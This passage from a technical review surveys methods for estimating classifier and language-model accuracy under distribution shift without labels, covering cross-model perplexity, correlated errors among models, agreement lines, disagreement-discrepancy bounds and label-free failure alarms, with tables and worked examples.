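Perplexity helped most on MMLU. The perplexity of OLMo-7B's answers under Qwen-7B, a model of similar size from another developer, gave an ROC-AUC of 0.896, whereas OLMo's own entropy gave 0.503, no better than guessing. But checking whether the two models gave the same answer worked better than either cross-model score on all four tests, and far better on mathematics. That check takes more compute, because the second model has to generate its own answer.

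### When perplexity ranks answers the wrong way round

On TriviaQA with a passage, Mistral-7B answered 64 percent of questions correctly and Qwen-7B 65 percent. Qwen's perplexity on Mistral's answers (cross-model perplexity) had a ROC-AUC of 0.421. A value below 0.5 means that Mistral's wrong answers tended to get lower perplexities than its right ones, which made the wrong answers look more trustworthy. Cross-model entropy still had a ROC-AUC of 0.766, and Mistral's own entropy had 0.847.

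Gorbett and Jana attribute the failure to shared weaknesses, because a second model with the same gaps in knowledge will not assign the wrong answer a low probability. This may be only part of the explanation, since Mistral's perplexity on its own answers, which doesn't involve Qwen, scored even lower, at 0.301. Perplexity also depends on wording, so a correct answer in an unexpected form can get a high value. The failure also occurs when the two models differ in accuracy. OLMo-7B was 13 points less accurate than Qwen-7B on the same questions, and perplexity still scored only 0.466.

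Even a high ROC-AUC would not be a forecast of accuracy, because it would stay the same if every perplexity doubled. To forecast a dataset's accuracy, someone would have to set a threshold using labelled questions and assume that it still suits the new ones. Gorbett and Jana tested ranking answers and routing doubtful questions to the stronger model, but they did not test forecasts of a dataset's accuracy.

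### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. The rate was 60 percent among 71 models on one public leaderboard, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard with more options per question, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same developer shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different developers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that erred on its questions chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

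These counts use only the chosen answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity measure, CAPA, that uses the full output probabilities. They argue that a divergence such as Jensen-Shannon is unsuitable for this purpose because it does not adjust for accuracy. Two accurate models have similar outputs simply because both are usually right. CAPA subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. For two models with outputs p and q on questions with K options,

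observed agreement = average of Σₖ pₖqₖ

chance agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (K − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where a and b are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. Suppose the observed agreement is 0.85 on questions with four options. If a and b are both 0.9, chance agreement is 0.81 and CAPA is 0.20. If they are both 0.5, chance agreement is 0.33 and CAPA is 0.78. At least 0.35 of the observed agreement must then be on wrong options, where chance would produce only 0.08. Calculating a and b requires labels, so CAPA can't measure overlap on unlabelled target data.

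Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The similarity of the models' mistakes, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy on both of their benchmarks. This complicates forecasting because a stronger reference makes fewer mistakes than a weak one, but those it does make may be more like the classifier's.

### What shared mistakes do to a forecast

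Suppose we use the answers of a reference with a 20 percent error rate to score two other models, one weaker than the reference and one stronger. Suppose also that when a model and the reference are both wrong, they give the same answer 60 percent of the time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9% | 3% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6% | 2% |
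| Only the reference wrong | 5% | 15% |
| Only the model wrong | 25% | 5% |
| Disagreement | 36% | 22% |
| Forecast accuracy | 64% | 78% |

The forecast is too high for the weaker model because shared mistakes outnumber the reference's other mistakes. For the stronger model, shared mistakes are fewer than the reference's other mistakes, so the forecast is 12 points too low.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one language model's answers to grade the others. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A similar bias can reverse a ranking. In Goel and colleagues' example, Qwen2.5-72B graded written answers without an answer key and marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B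 scored 41 percent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 percent.

Repeated answers from one model are not a substitute for a reference. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to each question in a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80 percent of the answers to a question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time.

A panel of different models helps less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Had their errors been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. Kohli estimates that the panel carried as much information as 2.18 independent votes. The test counts the majority view of 100 people as correct, and many items are ambiguous, so some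 shared errors may be reasonable readings.

Models also failed together on mathematics problems, which have clearer answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of mid-2026. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the overlap between pairs of models predicted 2.3 percent. Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails together, so a forecaster who has measured every pair can still underestimate how many mistakes the whole panel would miss.

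Choosing a reference from another model family has a modest effect. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The effect is small because, by the overlap formula, this drop in correlation lowers the share that both accept by only 1.6 points if each model accepts 20 percent of false claims.

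How differently two models write may be a more direct guide. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured this across 38 models by how poorly two models' replies to open-ended prompts compressed together, after correcting for length and the characters used. On all ten benchmarks, pairs that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers, even when comparing pairs with similar accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was only −0.216, so the measure can help a forecaster choose between candidate references but can't establish that any of them is independent.

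Some shared mistakes can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the error goes undetected, so this method gives a lower bound on the number of shared errors.

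Kim and colleagues recommend using labelled data to correct the error estimates for each pair of model and grader. A forecaster with labels only for the source data could measure how often the two models share mistakes there, but would have to assume that this rate stays the same on the target data.

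## Shifts on which the forecasts fail, and bounds as an alternative

Every forecast described so far relies on an assumption about the target data. Garg and colleagues proved that no method can avoid making one, even with perfect knowledge of the source data and the target inputs.

Suppose two relations between inputs and labels remain possible on the target, and a group of photographs contains more ships under the first than under the second. Suppose also that two classifiers differ only on this group, where one labels every photograph a ship and the other labels every photograph an airplane. The difference between their accuracies depends on how many of the group are ships, so at least one classifier's accuracy must change from one relation to the other. Any forecast computed from the photographs stays the same because the photographs do, so the forecast for that classifier must be wrong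 under at least one of the relations.

### The same photographs with different labels

Garg and colleagues illustrate the problem with two overlapping normal distributions, but an example with only two possible inputs makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose a poor camera records only whether an object's outline looks long or winged. It records 90 percent of ships and 40 percent of airplanes as long. The source data are half ships and half airplanes, so 65 percent of the outlines are long. A classifier that calls every long outline a ship and every winged one an airplane is wrong on 25 percent of the source data.

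In the target data, 80 percent of the outlines are long, and label shift and covariate shift can each explain the data exactly. Under label shift, ships and airplanes look the same as before but ships have become more common, and 80 of every 100 objects must be ships. Under covariate shift, the probability that an outline belongs to a ship is still 69 percent for long outlines and 14 percent for winged ones, so only 58 of every 100 objects are ships.

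The table adds a second, less certain network. The first and second networks give "ship" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for a long outline, and 0.2 and 0.4 for a winged outline.

| | If the shift is label shift | If the shift is covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ships per 100 objects | 80 | 58 |
| First network's average confidence | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Top-class disagreement | 0 | 0 |
| Hellinger disagreement | 0.24 | 0.24 |
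| True error rate of both networks | 16% | 27% |

Neither a different divergence nor many more networks would separate the columns, because every network would compute its outputs from the same outlines. A reference model trained on other labelled data can add outside knowledge, but the forecaster then has to assume that this knowledge applies to the target.

Labels from both datasets make it possible to measure a change in the relation between input and label. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, trains two classifiers to guess which dataset an example came from, one using only the input and the other using the input and its label. If the label improves the guesses, that relation must differ between the datasets. Over 202 pairs of datasets, this measure separated changed relations from pure covariate shifts perfectly (ROC-AUC 1.0). Distances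 between the input distributions scored 0.0 because they were always larger for the covariate shifts. Even with all the labels, the method can't detect a changed relation where the two datasets have no similar inputs.

### Tissue slides and wildlife photographs

Baek and colleagues found that the agreement line did not hold on the tissue slides of Camelyon17, which have two classes, or the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, which have 182. The table gives the fitted lines and then the forecasting errors.

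| | Tissue slides | Wildlife photographs |
|---|---|---|
| R squared, accuracy | 0.263 | 0.738 |
| R squared, agreement | 0.226 | 0.424 |
| Slope, accuracy | 0.373 | 0.700 |
| Slope, agreement | 0.381 | 0.411 |
| Error of ALine-D | 5.47 points | 4.95 points |
| Error of ALine-S | 8.31 points | 6.01 points |
| Error of average confidence | 13.30 points | 4.46 points |
| Error of thresholded confidence | 11.93 points | 12.12 points |
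| Error of difference of confidences | 13.57 points | 5.02 points |
| Error of agreement alone | 6.79 points | 7.35 points |

On the tissue slides, the two lines are almost the same. For a network with 95 percent source accuracy, the agreement line forecasts a target accuracy of 75.9 percent and the accuracy line 74.5 percent. But neither line describes individual networks well, because networks with the same source accuracy had very different target accuracies. ALine-S gives such networks the same forecast, while ALine-D can distinguish between them, which may be why its error was smaller. Baek and colleagues did not expect ALine-D to do well without a strong linear correlation and leave the reason to later work.

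On the wildlife photographs, the agreement and accuracy lines differ. At a source accuracy of 80 percent, the agreement line gives 59.9 percent and the accuracy line gives 71.0 percent. Average confidence had the smallest error here, half a point less than ALine-D, but its error on the tissue slides was more than twice that of ALine-D. A poor linear fit is therefore not enough reason to use average confidence instead.

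The wildlife photographs are also a borderline case. Miller and colleagues had listed them among the shifts with a strong relation between source and target accuracy, but Baek and colleagues measured an R squared of 0.738, just below the threshold under which they call the relation weak.

Ranking networks was difficult on both collections. In ODP-Bench, the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, no method's ranking of networks on the wildlife photographs correlated above 0.7 with the true order. Thresholded confidence had the highest correlation, 0.669, and the agreement line reached 0.508. On the tissue slides, where the agreement line tended to rank networks in reverse, optimal transport reached 0.796, and a method based on how far apart the predicted classes lie in a network's features reached 0.747.

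A poor linear fit reveals a shift that affects the networks' agreement unevenly, but not one that affects all the networks in the same way.

### Networks that all use the background

Suppose several networks classify ships and airplanes by the background alone, labelling water "ship" and sky "airplane". In the source data, 95 percent of objects have the usual background, but only 40 percent do in the target data, which includes many seaplanes on water and many ships photographed from below against the sky. Half the backgrounds are water in both datasets. The networks differ only in how often they mistake one background for the other, and each does so equally often on source and target.

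| Backgrounds misread | Source accuracy | ALine forecast | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93.2% | 93.2% | 40.4% |
| 10% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 42.0% |
| 20% | 77.0% | 77.0% | 44.0% |

If the networks misread backgrounds independently, the first two agree on 88.4 percent of the photographs in both the source and the target. Every other pair's agreement also stays the same, so the agreement line has a slope of 1, an intercept of 0 and an R squared of 1. Both ALine procedures then forecast no loss of accuracy.

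The other signals fail too. If the networks' probabilities depend only on the background they detect, their confidence, the divergences between their predictions and the proportions of their predicted classes all stay the same. This is a covariate shift, because each photograph's correct label is unchanged, and a network that used the object's shape could expose the mistakes. The signals fail here because these networks do not use that shape, whereas the outlines in the earlier example did not contain enough information for any network.

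Real networks learn such shortcuts. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that classifiers can come to rely on a misleading feature even in easy tasks where a reliable feature would be enough. Yu and colleagues describe an example from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs. Most blond people in its training set are women, so networks tend to classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. When the target contained only blond men, none of the ten methods ranked networks well. The agreement line's ranking had a correlation of 0.162 with the true order.

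Optimal transport did even worse, with correlations of −0.922 on the blond men and −0.960 on Waterbirds, where the target was water birds photographed on land. This is probably because each target contains only one class, which violates the method's assumption about class proportions. A network that correctly gives every bird the same class then appears to make many mistakes.

Yu and colleagues split PACS, a collection of photos, art, cartoons and sketches, by class to test whether restricting the target to one group was itself the problem. The PACS classes had no strong link to a misleading feature. The agreement line's correlation was between 0.677 and 0.916 on the seven classes, which supports their view that misleading features cause much of the failure. Forecasts can still work when backgrounds change. On NICO++, whose images differ in surroundings such as grass, rock or water, nine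 of the ten methods had correlations above 0.7, and the agreement line reached 0.932.

### When confidence still reveals the shortcut

A network may rely only partly on the background, and its confidence can then still be informative. Garg and colleagues prove that thresholded confidence gives the right forecast in a simple model of this kind. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence for the class "ship". For a ship, the object itself contributes between 1 and 5, with all values equally likely. The usual background adds 2, and the wrong one subtracts 2. The classifier predicts "ship" if the total is positive, and its confidence rises with the total's distance from zero. For airplanes, the signs are reversed.

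Ships on their usual background have totals between 3 and 7, and the classifier labels them all correctly. On the wrong background the totals run from −1 to 3, so it misclassifies a quarter of these ships. A quarter of these totals also lie within 0.5 of zero. If 10 percent of the source photographs have the wrong background, the error rate is 2.5 percent, and a threshold at a distance of 0.5 from zero gives a forecast that matches it. If the share rises to 60 percent, the error rate and the forecast both rise to 15 percent.

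The forecast's match with the actual error rate depends on the objects looking as distinct as before. Suppose fog limits their contribution to between 1 and 2. On the wrong background, all the totals are now between −1 and 0, so every answer is wrong, but only half the totals are within 0.5 of zero. With 60 percent of backgrounds wrong, the error rate is 60 percent and the forecast is 30 percent. Garg and colleagues point out that narrowing the range in this way can make the method overestimate accuracy.

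### New subtypes of familiar classes

A target can also contain subtypes absent from the training data of all the networks. Garg and colleagues tested this on four sets of ImageNet classes, with and without new subtypes. The table gives the mean absolute errors, in points, of forecasts from thresholded confidence and from the disagreement between two networks trained the same way.

| Classes | Thresholded confidence: familiar subtypes | Thresholded confidence: new subtypes | Disagreement: familiar subtypes | Disagreement: new subtypes |
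|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 broad classes | 4.19 | 6.63 | 10.71 | 20.61 |
| 30 broad classes | 7.64 | 10.57 | 12.92 | 23.16 |
| 17 living things | 4.21 | 11.39 | 9.87 | 23.53 |
| 26 non-living things | 10.26 | 18.26 | 16.63 | 29.56 |

The new subtypes roughly doubled the errors of the disagreement forecasts. Labelled examples of other shifts helped only partly. For the living things, Garg and colleagues used altered images of familiar subtypes to fit a line that predicts accuracy from the fall in confidence. On new subtypes, the line reduced the error of the difference of confidences from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but thresholded confidence had an error of 10.2 points without one.

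### When the best networks on the source do worst on the target

In the background example, the network that is best at recognising backgrounds has the highest source accuracy and the lowest target accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for this pattern in real data. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds and retrained only the final layer of each, with ten new seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

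For nearly all of the ten networks, the retrained versions with higher source accuracy tended to have lower target accuracy. The differences in source accuracy were small, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 final layers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These covered a wider range of accuracies and made the pattern much clearer. Target accuracy rose with source accuracy up to a point and then fell.

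Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because of the models they chose. When the team kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and put all ten networks in one plot, the falling trends disappeared, leaving a vertical band of classifiers with similar source accuracy and widely varying target accuracy. A single line through a mixed set of models can therefore hide a trade-off within each group.

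The researchers found inverse relations between source and target accuracy, of varying strength, on four of five other datasets. On Waterbirds and on a collection of research papers from different years, stopping training when source accuracy peaked meant missing the highest target accuracy. A forecaster who uses ALine-S with a rising line would rank the models in the wrong order, whether the cause is a misleading feature or the noisy training data that Sanyal and colleagues studied.

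### An upper bound from a trained critic

Because of these failures, a forecaster may prefer a cautious bound to a best guess. The calibration theorem for networks trained alike provides one, but the bound can be too low if calibration is measured on source data, as the CINIC-10 experiment indicated. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg train a second classifier to look for a bad case.

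Their starting point is that a classifier's error rate is its disagreement with the true labels. For a classifier h and any other way g of labelling the inputs, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

Δ(h, g) = disagreement of h and g on target − disagreement of h and g on source

If g is the true labelling, the two disagreements are error rates, so

target error = source error + Δ(h, truth)

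The last term is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the discrepancy of a critic, a classifier that they train to agree with h on the source data and disagree with it on the target data. If the critic can do this on many target inputs, the source data do not rule out a large error on the target.

The bound requires one assumption:

Δ(h, truth) ≤ Δ(h, critic)

Rosenfeld and Garg consider this assumption reasonable because the critic is trained to disagree with h, while the true labels were not chosen to make h wrong. The critic is only a linear layer on h's internal features or class scores, so it may be too simple to reproduce the true labelling. However, the assumption requires only that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labelling.

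With nₛ source and nₜ target examples, the following then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

target error ≤ measured source error + measured Δ(h, critic) + √((nₛ + 4nₜ) ln(1/δ) / (2nₛnₜ))

The square root is an allowance for sampling error. Suppose h has a source error of 8 percent, and the critic disagrees with it on 3 percent of the source data and 30 percent of the target data. With 10,000 examples of each and δ = 0.01, the allowance is 3.4 points. The target error is then at most 8 + (30 − 3) + 3.4 = 38.4 percent, so the target accuracy is at least 61.6 percent. Small samples make the bound much looser. Some target sets in the experiments had as few as 68 images, which would raise the allowance to about 19 points.

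In the example with long and winged outlines, the worst critic disagrees with the classifier on every long outline. These make up 65 percent of the source and 80 percent of the target, so the discrepancy is 15 points. Adding this to the source error of 25 percent gives a limit of 40 percent before the sampling allowance. Both possible error rates, 16 and 27 percent, are below this limit, so the forecaster doesn't have to know which kind of shift occurred. The error could still exceed the limit if the true labels had changed more drastically, for example if every long outline in the target were an airplane.

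The background example breaks the assumption. The networks' class scores have the same distribution on source and target, so any critic that uses only those scores disagrees equally often on both, and its discrepancy is zero. For the first network, the limit would be the source error of 6.8 percent plus the sampling allowance, but the true target error is 59.6 percent. A critic that uses the internal features could do better if those features still contain information about the object's shape.

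Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling effects, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. The impossibility proof still applies, but the assumption is explicit enough to suggest where the method will fail. One such case is domain-adversarial training, which adjusts a network's features so that source and target data are hard to tell apart. This also makes it hard for a critic to treat them differently, whether or not the classifier is accurate on the target.

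### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on eleven image collections, including the tissue slides, using classifiers trained in several ways. The table shows how often each method avoided overestimating accuracy, and its mean absolute error in points. An unbiased forecast would avoid overestimating about half the time.

| | Ordinary features: error | Ordinary features: not too high | Domain-adversarial features: error | Domain-adversarial features: not too high |
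|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12.2% | 10.8 | 1.7% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 | 18.3% |
| Optimal transport | 6.9 | 25.6% | 8.1 | 18.3% |
| Bound, critic on internal features | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| Bound, critic on class scores | 15.0 | 98.9% | 9.4 | 75.0% |
| Same, without the sampling allowance | 8.3 | 75.6% | 6.4 | 41.7% |

The bound from internal features never failed, but on ordinary features it was an average of 28 points below the true accuracy, so a user relying on it might reject many adequate classifiers. The bound from the critic on class scores roughly halved that gap and was almost always valid. As predicted, it failed more often on domain-adversarial features.

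A forecaster could also make the other methods more cautious by lowering every accuracy forecast by a fixed amount. Rosenfeld and Garg chose these corrections using all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. The corrected forecasts were somewhat less reliable than intended, and their average errors were larger than the bound's.

### A less pessimistic critic

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, argue that the critic is often more pessimistic than necessary. When some target images closely resemble source images, training pushes the critic to agree with the classifier on the source images and disagree on the similar target images. In simulations where the datasets overlapped heavily, the critic began to disagree with the classifier even on source data.

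Their method, overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy, first trains a network to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. It then multiplies each target input's contribution to the disagreement loss by the probability that the input comes from the target. Disagreement on an image that could easily have come from the source therefore counts for little when the critic is trained. The next table compares the two bounds in Mishra and Liu's tests, which added a collection of online comments to the image data.

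| | Original bound: error | Original bound: held | ODD: error | ODD: held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary features, critic on internal features | 28.4 | 100% | 25.4 | 98.9% |
| Ordinary features, critic on class scores | 15.3 | 98.9% | 11.9 | 93.4% |
| Domain-adversarial features, critic on internal features | 18.9 | 100% | 16.6 | 93.3% |
| Domain-adversarial features, critic on class scores | 8.8 | 75.0% | 7.4 | 73.3% |

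ODD was closer to the true accuracy than the original bound in every row, but it held less often. Both used δ = 0.01, which allows failures in 1 percent of cases. With ordinary features and a critic on class scores, ODD failed in 6.6 percent of cases. Where it failed and the original bound held, it overstated accuracy by an average of only 2.5 points. Mishra and Liu suspect that ODD sometimes overestimates the overlap.

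ODD also assumes that, within the overlap, the classifier makes no more mistakes on the target than on the source. This can fail, as it does for the outlines under covariate shift. Both kinds of outline are common in both datasets, so everything lies in the overlap, and the assumption limits the target error to the source error of 25 percent. The true target error is 27 percent, because the target has more of the long outlines, on which the classifier errs more often.

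### A flaw in the critic's training

Training a network requires a loss that changes smoothly with its outputs, but a count of disagreements changes in jumps. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore trained the critic with a smooth substitute. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that with more than two classes, minimising this substitute need not maximise the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a critic that can represent any function. They prove the same for the loss in Detectron, an earlier method for detecting harmful shifts.

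The problem arises for inputs that are somewhat more common in the target than in the source. Let r be an input's source frequency divided by its target frequency. Disagreeing on the input increases the discrepancy whenever r is below 1. The critic's loss for this input, relative to its target frequency, is

−r ln p + ln(1 + exp(s − s̄))

where p is the critic's probability for the class that h predicts, s is its score for that class and s̄ is its average score for the other classes. The first term rewards agreement on the source and the second rewards disagreement on the target. With K classes, the critic that minimises this loss agrees with h whenever r exceeds K/(2K − 2).

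For ten classes this limit is 0.56, so the critic makes the wrong choice for inputs with r between 0.56 and 1. At r = 0.8, the loss is lowest when the critic gives h's class a probability of 0.18 and each of the other nine classes 0.09. The critic therefore agrees with h, although disagreeing would increase the discrepancy. With two classes the limit is 1, so the problem disappears.

A critic that disagrees too little makes the upper bound too low, and possibly invalid. This correction therefore has the opposite effect to ODD, which makes the critic disagree less. Marchant and colleagues found that ODD's loss has the same inconsistency.

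They propose replacing the second term with −ln(1 − p), which penalises the probability of h's class regardless of the other scores. They give a proof that the new loss is consistent for any number of classes, but a direct calculation suggests that consistency needs a further condition. At r = 0.8, the new loss is lowest at p = 0.44. If the critic gives the remaining 0.56 to a single class, it disagrees with h, as it should. If it spreads the 0.56 evenly over nine classes, each gets 0.06 and the critic still agrees with h, at the same loss. Minimising the new loss therefore allows the critic to disagree with h, which the old loss ruled out, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

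The new loss did better in practice, giving the larger discrepancy in almost 80 percent of 130 combinations of shift and classifier. Marchant and colleagues also altered some of the target images to make the bound fail. With half the images altered, the new loss gave a larger discrepancy than two earlier losses in every case. The resulting bounds stayed closer to their stated failure rates than before, but bounds from both losses still failed too often when the permitted rate was very low.

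### Disagreement as an alarm

Some users need only a warning that a classifier has become less accurate. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, by Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, describes D3M, which bases such a warning on disagreement between predictions. The classifier's final layer represents a range of plausible class scores for each input. D3M draws many alternative sets of predictions from these ranges and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the classifier's usual predictions.

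D3M first repeats this on many random samples of source data. To limit false alarms on source data to 5 percent, it sets the threshold at the rate that only 5 percent of these samples exceed. It then does the same for each new unlabelled batch and raises an alarm if the batch's rate reaches the threshold. Unlike the critic methods, it doesn't train a new model for each batch or need the training data after deployment.

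On tissue slides from a new hospital, D3M detected the loss of accuracy in 89 percent of batches of 10 images and 99 percent of batches of 50. On CIFAR-10.1, a milder shift, the rates were 40 and 74 percent. Detectron, which does train new models, had rates of 97 and 96 percent on the tissue slides and 37 and 83 percent on CIFAR-10.1. Replacing Detectron's loss with the one from Marchant and colleagues raised its ROC-AUC for detecting a shift in five-class heart disease data from 0.821 to 0.908 with ten patients.

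D3M can still miss a loss of accuracy if the classifier's features don't capture what has changed, for example because they record only the background. But unlike measures of distribution shift, it can ignore harmless changes. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on hospital records, with a classifier that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. The patients' data changed over several years from 2017, but the classifier's performance barely fell. Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler measures of the shift raised many alarms, while D3M stayed quiet. The researchers also trained a classifier on patients aged 18 to 52, then added growing numbers of patients over 85. Its performance fell, and D3M raised the alarm more often as the share of older patients increased.
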